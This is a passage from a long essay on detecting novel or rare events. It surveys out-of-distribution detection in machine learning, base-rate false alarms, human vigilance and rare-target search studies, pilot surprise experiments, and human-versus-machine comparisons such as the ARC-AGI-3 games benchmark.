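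Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and the distance score had an AUROC of 53.7 per cent. Confidence scores can also make familiar images look new. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects have more than one reasonable label, so the network divides its probability among the labels. When these photographs were the familiar cases, the AUROC against new ones was only about 60 per cent.

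Using disagreement among models to detect new cases has a related problem. As training data accumulate, the models converge on the same answers, but the world contains just as many new things as before. In an experiment with three categories, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added familiar training data.

Adding a category for "anything else" helps a network detect some new cases but not others. The researchers tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as new, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models help more. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that detection improves with model size, and Li and colleagues agree that training on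 many categories is useful. But even in the largest model Li and colleagues tested, new and familiar images in a hard set overlapped so much that any detector using the model's features would have an error rate above 5 per cent.

This criticism matters less if the aim is to catch mistakes. A person supervising a classifier mostly wants to know when it is wrong, whether or not the case is new, and confidence is a fairly good guide to that. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on the ten categories of animals and vehicles, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93 per cent. Some new cases also need no alarm. A good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog correctly, for example. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers lowered its accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures by more than 10 per cent.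 An engineer who improves the detection of unfamiliar objects may therefore make the classifier less accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

### What no detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could learn to detect novelty in general. They define detection as learnable if a method, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as we like to the best achievable error rate, whatever new cases turn up later. The method trains only on familiar examples and doesn't know how common new cases will be.

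A simple example shows why a system trained only on familiar cases may be unable to learn to detect new ones. Suppose every picture is the same grey blur, whether it comes from a familiar object or a new one, and a share α of the blurs is new. Calling every blur familiar gives an error rate of α, and calling every blur new gives 1 − α. The best choice depends on whether α is above or below one half, but more training data cannot help the system choose, because the data contain only familiar blurs and are identical in both situations.

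Fang and colleagues proved that, because of such overlaps, no method can learn detection across all possible combinations of familiar and new cases. They also proved that detection can't be learned across all combinations without overlap if the available rules have limited complexity, can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar, and include, for every input, at least one rule that labels it new. Such rules can't trace every possible boundary, so for some arrangements no single rule gets both groups right, and the best compromise again depends on how common new cases are. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extended the impossibility results to AUROC-type measures, which do not depend on how common new cases are.

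Under the same theory, detection is learnable in some cases, such as when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, which fits the better scores on easy sets. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this standard lets the amount of data needed vary with the problem. That is reasonable for theory, but an engineer who doesn't know which problem he faces can't tell when he has enough data. The theorems rule out a universal guarantee but don't give the failure rate of a particular detector on a particular road.

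### Models trained on the web

Vision-language models learn to match pictures with text, usually from enormous web collections. To use one as a classifier, an engineer gives it a list of category names and takes the name that best matches the picture. Some detectors add a second list of names for things outside the categories, and raise an alarm if that list accounts for too much of the picture's total similarity to the names. A language model can write the second list. The method works best when something on the second list resembles what turns up, so it still depends on anticipating the kind of thing that might appear.

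On easy cases such systems can be nearly perfect. The detector in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), built on a language model that handles both images and text, had an average AUROC of 99.56 per cent across four tests in which the familiar categories were birds, cars, food and pets. Results on harder or more specialised images are much worse. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models with seven detectors that used only the names of the ImageNet categories. For at least one model, even the best of these detectors classified 87 per cent of the new photographs as familiar. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors based on CLIP, a vision-language model, on industrial images of almonds. They generally did worse than specialised methods.

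In these tests, a "new" case is one missing from a given list, which does not make it unprecedented. A model trained on the web has probably seen many Denison barbs, so a test that treats this fish as new measures whether the model can tell that it is not on the list. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that evaluations commonly fix in advance which data count as familiar and which as new, and that existing detection methods do not directly compare how well different pretrained models recognise the same concepts.

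Language models also give confident answers to unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues tested BART, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was right 96.3 per cent of the time on its usual material. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other collections. Confidence-based detectors, set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pairs, accepted more than 95 per cent of the pairs from one collection and more than 92 per cent from the other. However, one of those collections poses almost the same task, so the model's confident answers there may well have been correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Meta's LLaMA models in which further training on familiar text could improve detection. All these tests concern detectors that engineers attach to a model, so a high detection score doesn't show whether a chatbot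 will reply "I don't know" to an unfamiliar question.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when new cases are rare. Suppose 1 case in 100,000 is new, and a detector catches 95 per cent of new cases with false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 cases it will catch 0.95 new ones on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. In general, if p is the share of cases that are new, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

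P(new, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| False alarms on familiar cases | Total alarms for each real one |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,050 |
| 0.1 per cent | 106 |
| 0.01 per cent | 12 |
| 0.001 per cent | 2 |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of new cases. Conformal prediction would require setting aside at least 99,999 familiar cases, all exchangeable with the next one, to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent.

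The assumed 1 per cent is also optimistic. In the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best combination caught at most 49 per cent of new photographs with false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. With 1 new case in 100,000, that would mean about 10,000 false alarms for each new case caught. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an average error of 51 per cent for plain confidence on the easy ImageNet sets. The paper seems to use OpenOOD's definition of this error, since its AUROC figures match OpenOOD's. If so, plain confidence raises false alarms on about half of familiar pictures when it catches 95 per cent of new ones.

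The usual benchmark scores don't reflect this problem. AUROC doesn't change with the share of new cases, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that it is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other. One of the hard sets in OpenOOD has more new photographs (49,000) than familiar ones (45,000).

An operator using the 1 per cent detector on 1,000 cases a day would get about ten alarms a day, but a real one only every three and a half months. Dismissing every alarm without looking would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Checking them properly, at a minute each, would take more than 17 hours for each real event. People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, so the operator may overlook the real one even after checking.

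A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 1 in 12 of the cases that both detectors flagged would be real. But two scores from the same network often make the same errors. When Li and colleagues added the confidence and distance scores together, the combination helped on some sets and had no clear advantage on others.

If a machine has an inexpensive safe default, it can use it on every alarm, and nobody has to decide whether each alarm is real. If the default costs c each time and prevents a loss of L when the case really is new, this is worthwhile as long as L is more than about 1,050 times c. For example, if a letter-sorting machine can drop a doubtful letter into a tray for 10 pence, it should do so if a mistake on a new kind of letter would cost more than £105. The default is much more disruptive for a driverless car. If the car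 checked its surroundings once a second and stopped at every alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would stop it 36 times an hour, and stopping in moving traffic can itself cause a crash.

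## Experiments on people who meet rare events

If a novelty detector raises a thousand false alarms for each real one, somebody has to find the real one. The old formula relies on people being able to do this and then knowing how to respond. Psychologists have tested both abilities since the 1940s, mostly with rare events and occasionally with nearly unprecedented ones. People are bad at noticing such events, and how well they respond depends largely on how closely the event resembles something they have practised.

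### Two hours watching a clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a two-hour test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. In the results he published in 1948, people missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

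People tend to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Some early experiments suggested that people see the signals as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Others suggested that people become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal. Klein and Feltmate add the possibility that people stop attending to the display part of the time. That would produce fewer reports of any kind, and researchers would find it hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

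### Missing what is seldom there

Mackworth's signals vanished within a second, so a brief lapse of attention could make someone miss one. Airport screeners and radiologists can keep a picture on the screen until they decide to move on, but people still miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

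People miss rarer targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

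Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists who specialise in breast screening, where about three or four women in every thousand have cancer. The radiologists read the same set of cases, which included known cancers, once during their ordinary clinical work and once in a session where cancers were common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30 per cent of the cancers in clinical work and 12 per cent in the other session. Because the cancers were the same, differences in how hard they were to see can't explain the gap.

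### A stricter threshold and an earlier stop

Signal detection theory explains how people can miss more targets without getting worse at telling them apart from harmless items. Suppose we could score how dangerous each bag looks to a screener. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a knife average 2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the screener's sensitivity. The screener opens any bag that scores above a threshold, called the criterion.

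The table shows what happens in 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a knife.

| Threshold | Share of knives missed | Share of harmless bags opened | Knives missed | Harmless bags opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 3 | 155 |
| 1.75 | 40% | 4% | 8 | 39 |

Raising the threshold makes the screener miss more than twice as many knives, although the sensitivity is 2 in both rows. It also reduces the total number of errors by more than two thirds, so a screener who wanted only to minimize errors would choose the higher threshold. That choice is wrong if missing one knife does more harm than about two dozen needless searches.

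*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that journals may have favored striking results. The paper also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria.

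Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people also took less time to decide that nothing was there as targets became rarer. They concluded that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before calling an item a target and how long they search before stopping. Search time may matter less in moving displays, where *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how much evidence people need.

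### What reduces the misses

Some misses are what Reason called slips. A person who has pressed "nothing there" fifty times in a row may press it again before finishing the search. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people could correct many of these errors when allowed to change their last response. But in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their responses did not remove the effect of rarity. Hasty button presses therefore explain some misses in simple laboratory tasks, but probably not most misses at an airport.

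Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right, then returning to long stretches with few targets and no feedback. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as expected if the bursts had lowered their thresholds.

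In a search with few targets, people who get feedback are told almost every time that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every picture made the threshold shift larger. They suggest that laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem, since screeners at work seldom learn straight away whether they were right. In one test of spotting road hazards, rarity had its usual effect only when people received feedback.

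Another approach is to mix in pictures with known targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced misses in a search for letters. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers inserted that kind. A supervisor could use this method to keep screeners alert to knives, but it would help much less with finding a weapon that nobody had thought to insert.

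### The gorilla in the lung scan

In all these searches, people knew what they were looking for. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts would notice something they had no reason to expect. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five sets of lung scans. In the last set they inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, although eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

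This failure to see something obvious while concentrating on something else is called inattentional blindness. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so a radiologist searching for bright spots had a reason to ignore it. Missing a cartoon also doesn't harm a patient. But the radiologists were doing a normal part of their job with their full attention, so boredom is not a good explanation. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar tests with unexpected objects that did matter medically, such as a large breast mass.

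Expertise helped the radiologists only a little. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that four of them saw the gorilla, while no untrained person doing the same task did, and argues that expertise can also make this blindness worse.

People also do badly when they know only roughly what to look for. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, observers searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to broad categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, observers missed 9 per cent of the specific objects and 23 per cent of the category targets. When category targets made up only a fifth of the total, observers missed 5 per cent of the specific objects and 37.5 per cent of the category targets. An operator told to watch for "anything unusual" is searching for a broad category with very few examples.

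### Learning the odds from experience

People also have to judge how likely a rare event is to decide how much to prepare for it. Their judgments depend on how they learned the odds. In *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the probabilities. The others could press each of two on-screen buttons as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then made one choice that counted.

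In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had sampled the buttons.

The simplest explanation is that they had not seen the large loss often enough. Students typically pressed each button about seven times. The chance of seven presses without a 10 per cent event is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, so about half of the people who sample this much will never see the large loss. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* describes a second explanation, that people give more weight to recent outcomes, which were probably ordinary. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people underweighted rare outcomes less if these were also the most extreme, but rarity had a considerably stronger effect than extremeness.

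People who read about a risk tend to make the opposite error and give small stated probabilities too much weight. So a new operator who has just read the safety manual may worry too much about a failure that a colleague with twenty uneventful years hardly considers. The button experiments involve small sums and no training, while professionals usually have both experience and statistics. Still, the experiments suggest that a long uneventful career can make a person less prepared for a disaster.

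### The same emergency at an unexpected moment

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment that Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published in 2013. In a simulator, eighteen working pilots of the Boeing 747 faced a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, all of which pilots practise in their regular training. Every pilot responded correctly when the researchers presented each event as instructors normally do, but when the same events came unexpectedly, the responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

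The pilots knew the procedures in both cases. In training they also know in advance which procedure they will need, so they get little practice in recognising the problem and choosing a response. Similarly, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, a paper on simulators, reports that in one scenario fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed a stall-recovery procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

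Psychologists who study pilots distinguish startle, a brief stress reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, which occurs when events do not fit the pilot's understanding of the situation. A surprised pilot has to find a new explanation before choosing an action. This takes deliberate reasoning, which stress makes harder. In Rasmussen's terms, the pilot knows a suitable rule but must first use knowledge-based thinking to identify it.

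Varied training can help. In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands had twenty airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised the same failures repeatedly. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures and varied details such as the wind and the side that failed, and at first told the pilots only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

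The pilots then took a test that combined the two failures. The right engine slowly lost power on take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. When one engine is weaker, the aircraft tends to roll and turn towards that side. At low speed the controls can't overcome this, so adding power to the good engine makes the roll and turn worse. The pilots had practised managing uneven power but not landing in this condition. Nine of the ten with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the other eight lost control in the air, and three pilots in that group had responded to the roll by adding power.

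In a separate test, the airspeed indicator began to show a falling speed although the aircraft was flying normally, a fault unrelated to anything the pilots had practised. The two groups did about equally well, and those who identified the problem took about two minutes on average. Varied practice had prepared pilots for a new combination of familiar problems but hadn't measurably helped them with a different kind of problem. Varied training data help a learned system in much the same limited way. The practice was very short, and the researchers tested the pilots the same day, so this experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

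### When experts improvise well

The best evidence for the old formula comes from studies of experts at work. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and examined 156 of their decisions, most of them made in less than a minute. The commanders compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of these decisions. In most cases they recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of an action that would normally work. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A commander who has time imagines carrying out the action, and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem.

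Experience can also help a commander recognize that a case is new. Klein described a lieutenant whose crew were spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon after. The main fire had been in the basement. Consistent with the formula, he recognized that the case was new because he knew from many ordinary fires how this one should have behaved.

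These studies rely on people's memories of their own decisions, and nobody can rerun a fire to see whether another choice would have been better. Commanders also tend to remember hunches that came true. Experienced commanders see serious fires fairly often, so most of the decisions in the interviews were responses to familiar kinds of events.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, had long been more sceptical of experts than Klein. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for such expertise. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen next. Second, the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or predict political events years ahead do not. Kahneman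 and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

Nobody has practised an unprecedented event, but an expert's intuition can still help if the event obeys familiar regularities, as the basement fire did. If it doesn't, the expert may confidently act on the wrong pattern. Experience with many kinds of trouble should make intuition more likely to help. In an experiment with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to respond to unreliable airspeed readings, compared with 43 seconds for airline pilots. The sample is small and test pilots differ from airline pilots in other ways, but the result agrees with Cummings's view that dealing with failures builds more expertise than uneventful hours do.

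### What simulators leave out

Simulator experiments probably overstate how well people handle real emergencies, because pilots in an experiment expect something to go wrong, while on an ordinary flight they have good reason to expect that nothing will. In the Dutch experiment, pilots rated their surprise during the main test at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their startle somewhat lower. Real emergencies may surprise people far more. Simulators can also bias results in the other direction, because people who know that nobody can die may try less hard or take risks they would never take with passengers aboard.

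Researchers can properly surprise each participant only once or twice, because after that participants expect another failure. The experiments are therefore small. All 18 of Casner's pilots succeeded on the familiar versions of each event, but that result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent. Experiments of this size can detect a large difference, such as nine landings against two, but are too small to estimate how often a trained crew would fail in an emergency.

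The events are also limited to what a researcher can imagine and program. Engineers use data to match the simulator's model to the real aircraft within set tolerances, but *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* notes that data on fully developed stalls can be hard to obtain. In such conditions the simulator may be extrapolating, and a pilot who recovers correctly in it may find that the real aircraft behaves differently.

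## Experiments that give people and machines the same new tasks

The simulator studies compared pilots only with other pilots. To compare people with machines directly, researchers need a task that is new to both. Such tasks are hard to find because the machine may have trained on much of the web and the person has decades of experience. The two sides also need similar practice, time and information, which few experiments have given them. People began far ahead at recognising distorted pictures and at working out one family of unfamiliar games, but within a few years the best machines had overtaken them at both.

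### Distorted pictures

The longest-running comparison uses photographs that researchers have degraded with blur, visual noise and similar effects. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that people were far better than neural networks at recognising what such pictures showed. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered or unusual pictures. By then the best networks beat people on most of the sets, at least when people had to rely on a quick first impression.

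However, some of those networks had learned from as many as a billion images, and the web contains many blurred and grainy photographs, so the distortions may no longer have been new to them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures with the standard test distortions in a large public collection of web images. They therefore invented six distortions that the web was unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs with matching colours, another lightens and darkens alternate squares like a chessboard, and a third covers the picture with scraps cut from other pictures.

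Nineteen students sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose an answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the best person and the best listed network chosen separately for each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
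| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Chessboard lighting | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Overlaid shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Overlaid scraps | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best single network averaged 67.5 per cent over all six, compared with 47.0 per cent for the average person. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54.1 per cent. The distortions seem to have been new to the networks, because training on them greatly improved accuracy. One network's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent after it trained on about 336,000 pictures with these distortions.

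The conditions were not quite equal, because people had only a few seconds per picture. The networks may also have done better partly by using the background. Even at the strongest setting, where the scraps covered about 92 per cent of the object, some networks named it correctly. A network that relies on the background might fail on a boat lying across a road, like the one whose training pictures showed camels only in deserts.

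Machines also remain fragile in ways that are hard to predict. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 133 kinds of alteration to the pictures in two standard tests of vision-language models. Resampling or warping a picture lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points, and mild changes of this sort often lowered it more than changes of colour or lighting that looked much worse. A supervisor therefore can't reliably judge by eye which pictures the machine will get wrong.

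In *DistortBench* (2026), the best of 18 models was about as good as the average person at identifying how a picture had been distorted, which is a different skill from recognising the object in it. The model was right 61.9 per cent of the time and the average person 60.2 per cent. A majority vote among people reached 65.7 per cent, but it covered only 233 pictures, so its lead over the best model is uncertain.

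### Whether both fail on the same pictures

Accuracy alone can't test the third claim in the old argument, that the errors of each side fall mainly on cases the other would get right. For this, researchers calculate a number called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the person and the network are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. κ is 1 if they err on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their errors overlap only by chance. In the experiment by Li, Klein and colleagues, κ was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same range as in 2021. Both teams concluded that people and networks make different errors.

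But a positive κ also means that they share more errors than chance would produce. Suppose a person is right on 50 per cent of pictures and a network on 60 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on half the pictures. If κ is 0.3, that share rises to 65 per cent, and both are wrong on 27.5 per cent. The network is wrong on 40 pictures in every 100, and the person gets only 12 or 13 of those right. In this example the person would correct fewer than a third of the network's errors, even if somebody always knew which of the two to believe. That gain would still be useful, but it is much smaller than the third claim implies.

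### Games whose rules change

A distorted picture has the same correct answer as a clear one, but changing a game can change what the player has to do. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded a programme called SAIL-ON to develop AI systems that adapt to situations their developers did not anticipate. In its standard test, a player gets a series of normal tasks, then the game changes without warning and stays changed. Testers score separately whether the player notices the change and how well the player copes with it.

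Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, applied this test to a version of Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They made eight changes to the game, including upside-down gravity, magnetic blocks, a storm and a slingshot on the opposite side, and applied each to five kinds of puzzle. They compared 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players, with 11 programs.

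People noticed the change in 96 per cent of trials, usually on the first changed task. The best program detected it in about 45 per cent, after about eight tasks on average. The comparison favoured people in two ways. First, the researchers asked them after every task whether anything was new, which suggested that something would change. Second, a trial counted as a success only if the player had raised no earlier false alarm, and people played at most four normal tasks while programs played up to 40. A player who wrongly reports a change after 5 per cent of normal tasks would fail 10 per cent of trials with two normal tasks, but 64 per cent of trials with 20.

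The machines had some advantages in coping with the change. The researchers told the learning programs when it came and gave each program 40 changed tasks, while people got four. People still passed 84 per cent of their last two tasks, averaged over the eight changes, while the two best programs passed about 44 per cent of their last 20. With the magnetic blocks, these two programs did slightly better than people, although not within the first four tasks. With upside-down gravity or the slingshot on the other side, the two programs passed almost none of the tasks, because they aimed with a supplied calculator that assumed the normal arrangement. People passed more than 90 per cent of the tasks in both cases.

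Noticing a change and coping with it were partly independent. When an upward air current grew stronger in the simplest puzzles, people adapted equally well whether or not they had reported a change. They apparently saw that a shot had missed and adjusted their aim. In a few of the other puzzles, people who took longer to notice the change also coped worse.

Researchers can also test players by making a game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games without retraining the programs that had learned them over 200 million frames, or more than 38 days of continuous play. In Pong, an electronic version of table tennis, such programs can learn to locate the ball from the position of the opponent's bat, which follows it. If the opponent stands still while the ball is on its way back, a program that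 relies on the bat can no longer locate the ball this way, although the game is no harder for a person.

All the programs scored worse on the altered games overall. The researchers also recruited 128 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and an altered version. People adapted far better than the programs, but they had 15 minutes to adjust to the new version, whereas the programs could no longer learn. One program, IMPALA, lost points on the altered games but still averaged more than expert human players score on the originals. A machine can therefore adapt worse than a person and still perform better, much as a machine that fails on every exception can make fewer errors overall.

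Programs trained on a single game are poor stand-ins for today's general-purpose models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 517 people with five leading general-purpose models. Both groups could explore 43 small grid worlds with no goal and no time limit. They then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, report when the rules had changed or plan a way to reach a given arrangement. People did substantially better, which the researchers attributed to how participants explored and revised their beliefs. Within a year, a newer test showed that such a gap can close quickly.

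### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions to measure how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, released a set of 135 small games called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting and then apply that knowledge to a series of harder levels.

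The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) tried to make the games in *ARC-AGI-3* new to everyone. Its designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared each game with the others in the set. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made those unlike the public ones. The games still rely on ideas that people learn early in life, such as solid objects, gravity and things that pursue goals, so they are new combinations of familiar elements.

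To score a machine, the testers count its actions on each level and compare them with those of people who finished the same level on their first attempt. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing such games, gives the formula in the official scoring program:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the machine's number of actions and h is the median for the people who finished. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the median scores 25 per cent for the level, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. To limit costs, the testers stop a machine at five times the human median, when finishing the level would score 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

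### What "100 per cent solvable" means

The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. It recruited more than 450 members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, gave each game to about ten of them and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The figure therefore means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

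This makes the human baseline demanding, since it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would give the result they wanted. The criticism is partly fair, because the headline compared what two people in ten could do with the average score of one model. But a model that completed games as often as the public did would have scored far above 1 per cent unless it wasted very many moves.

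The 42 per cent figure may also understate what people can do. Participants received $5 for each game they solved, and those who failed typically gave up after about six minutes, although they had 20. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post about an earlier test in the series, points out that paying people this way in a fixed session rewards them for abandoning hard puzzles.

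### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months

The best model at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. That figure uses the baseline the foundation adopted in April, which is the median player instead of the second-best. A model that finished only the easy first level of every six-level game, as efficiently as the median player who finished it, would have scored 4.8 per cent. Opus 4.6 therefore either seldom finished that level or took several times as many actions as the median player.

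In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games that the ARC Prize foundation uses to test commercial models, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and it determines what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves as well, and to condense long histories. ARC Prize reports both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

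Memory affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retained reasoning and condensed histories greatly improved the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which many readers saw side by side, came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

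The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago and don't have to start each move from written notes, although those in San Francisco had no scratch pad.

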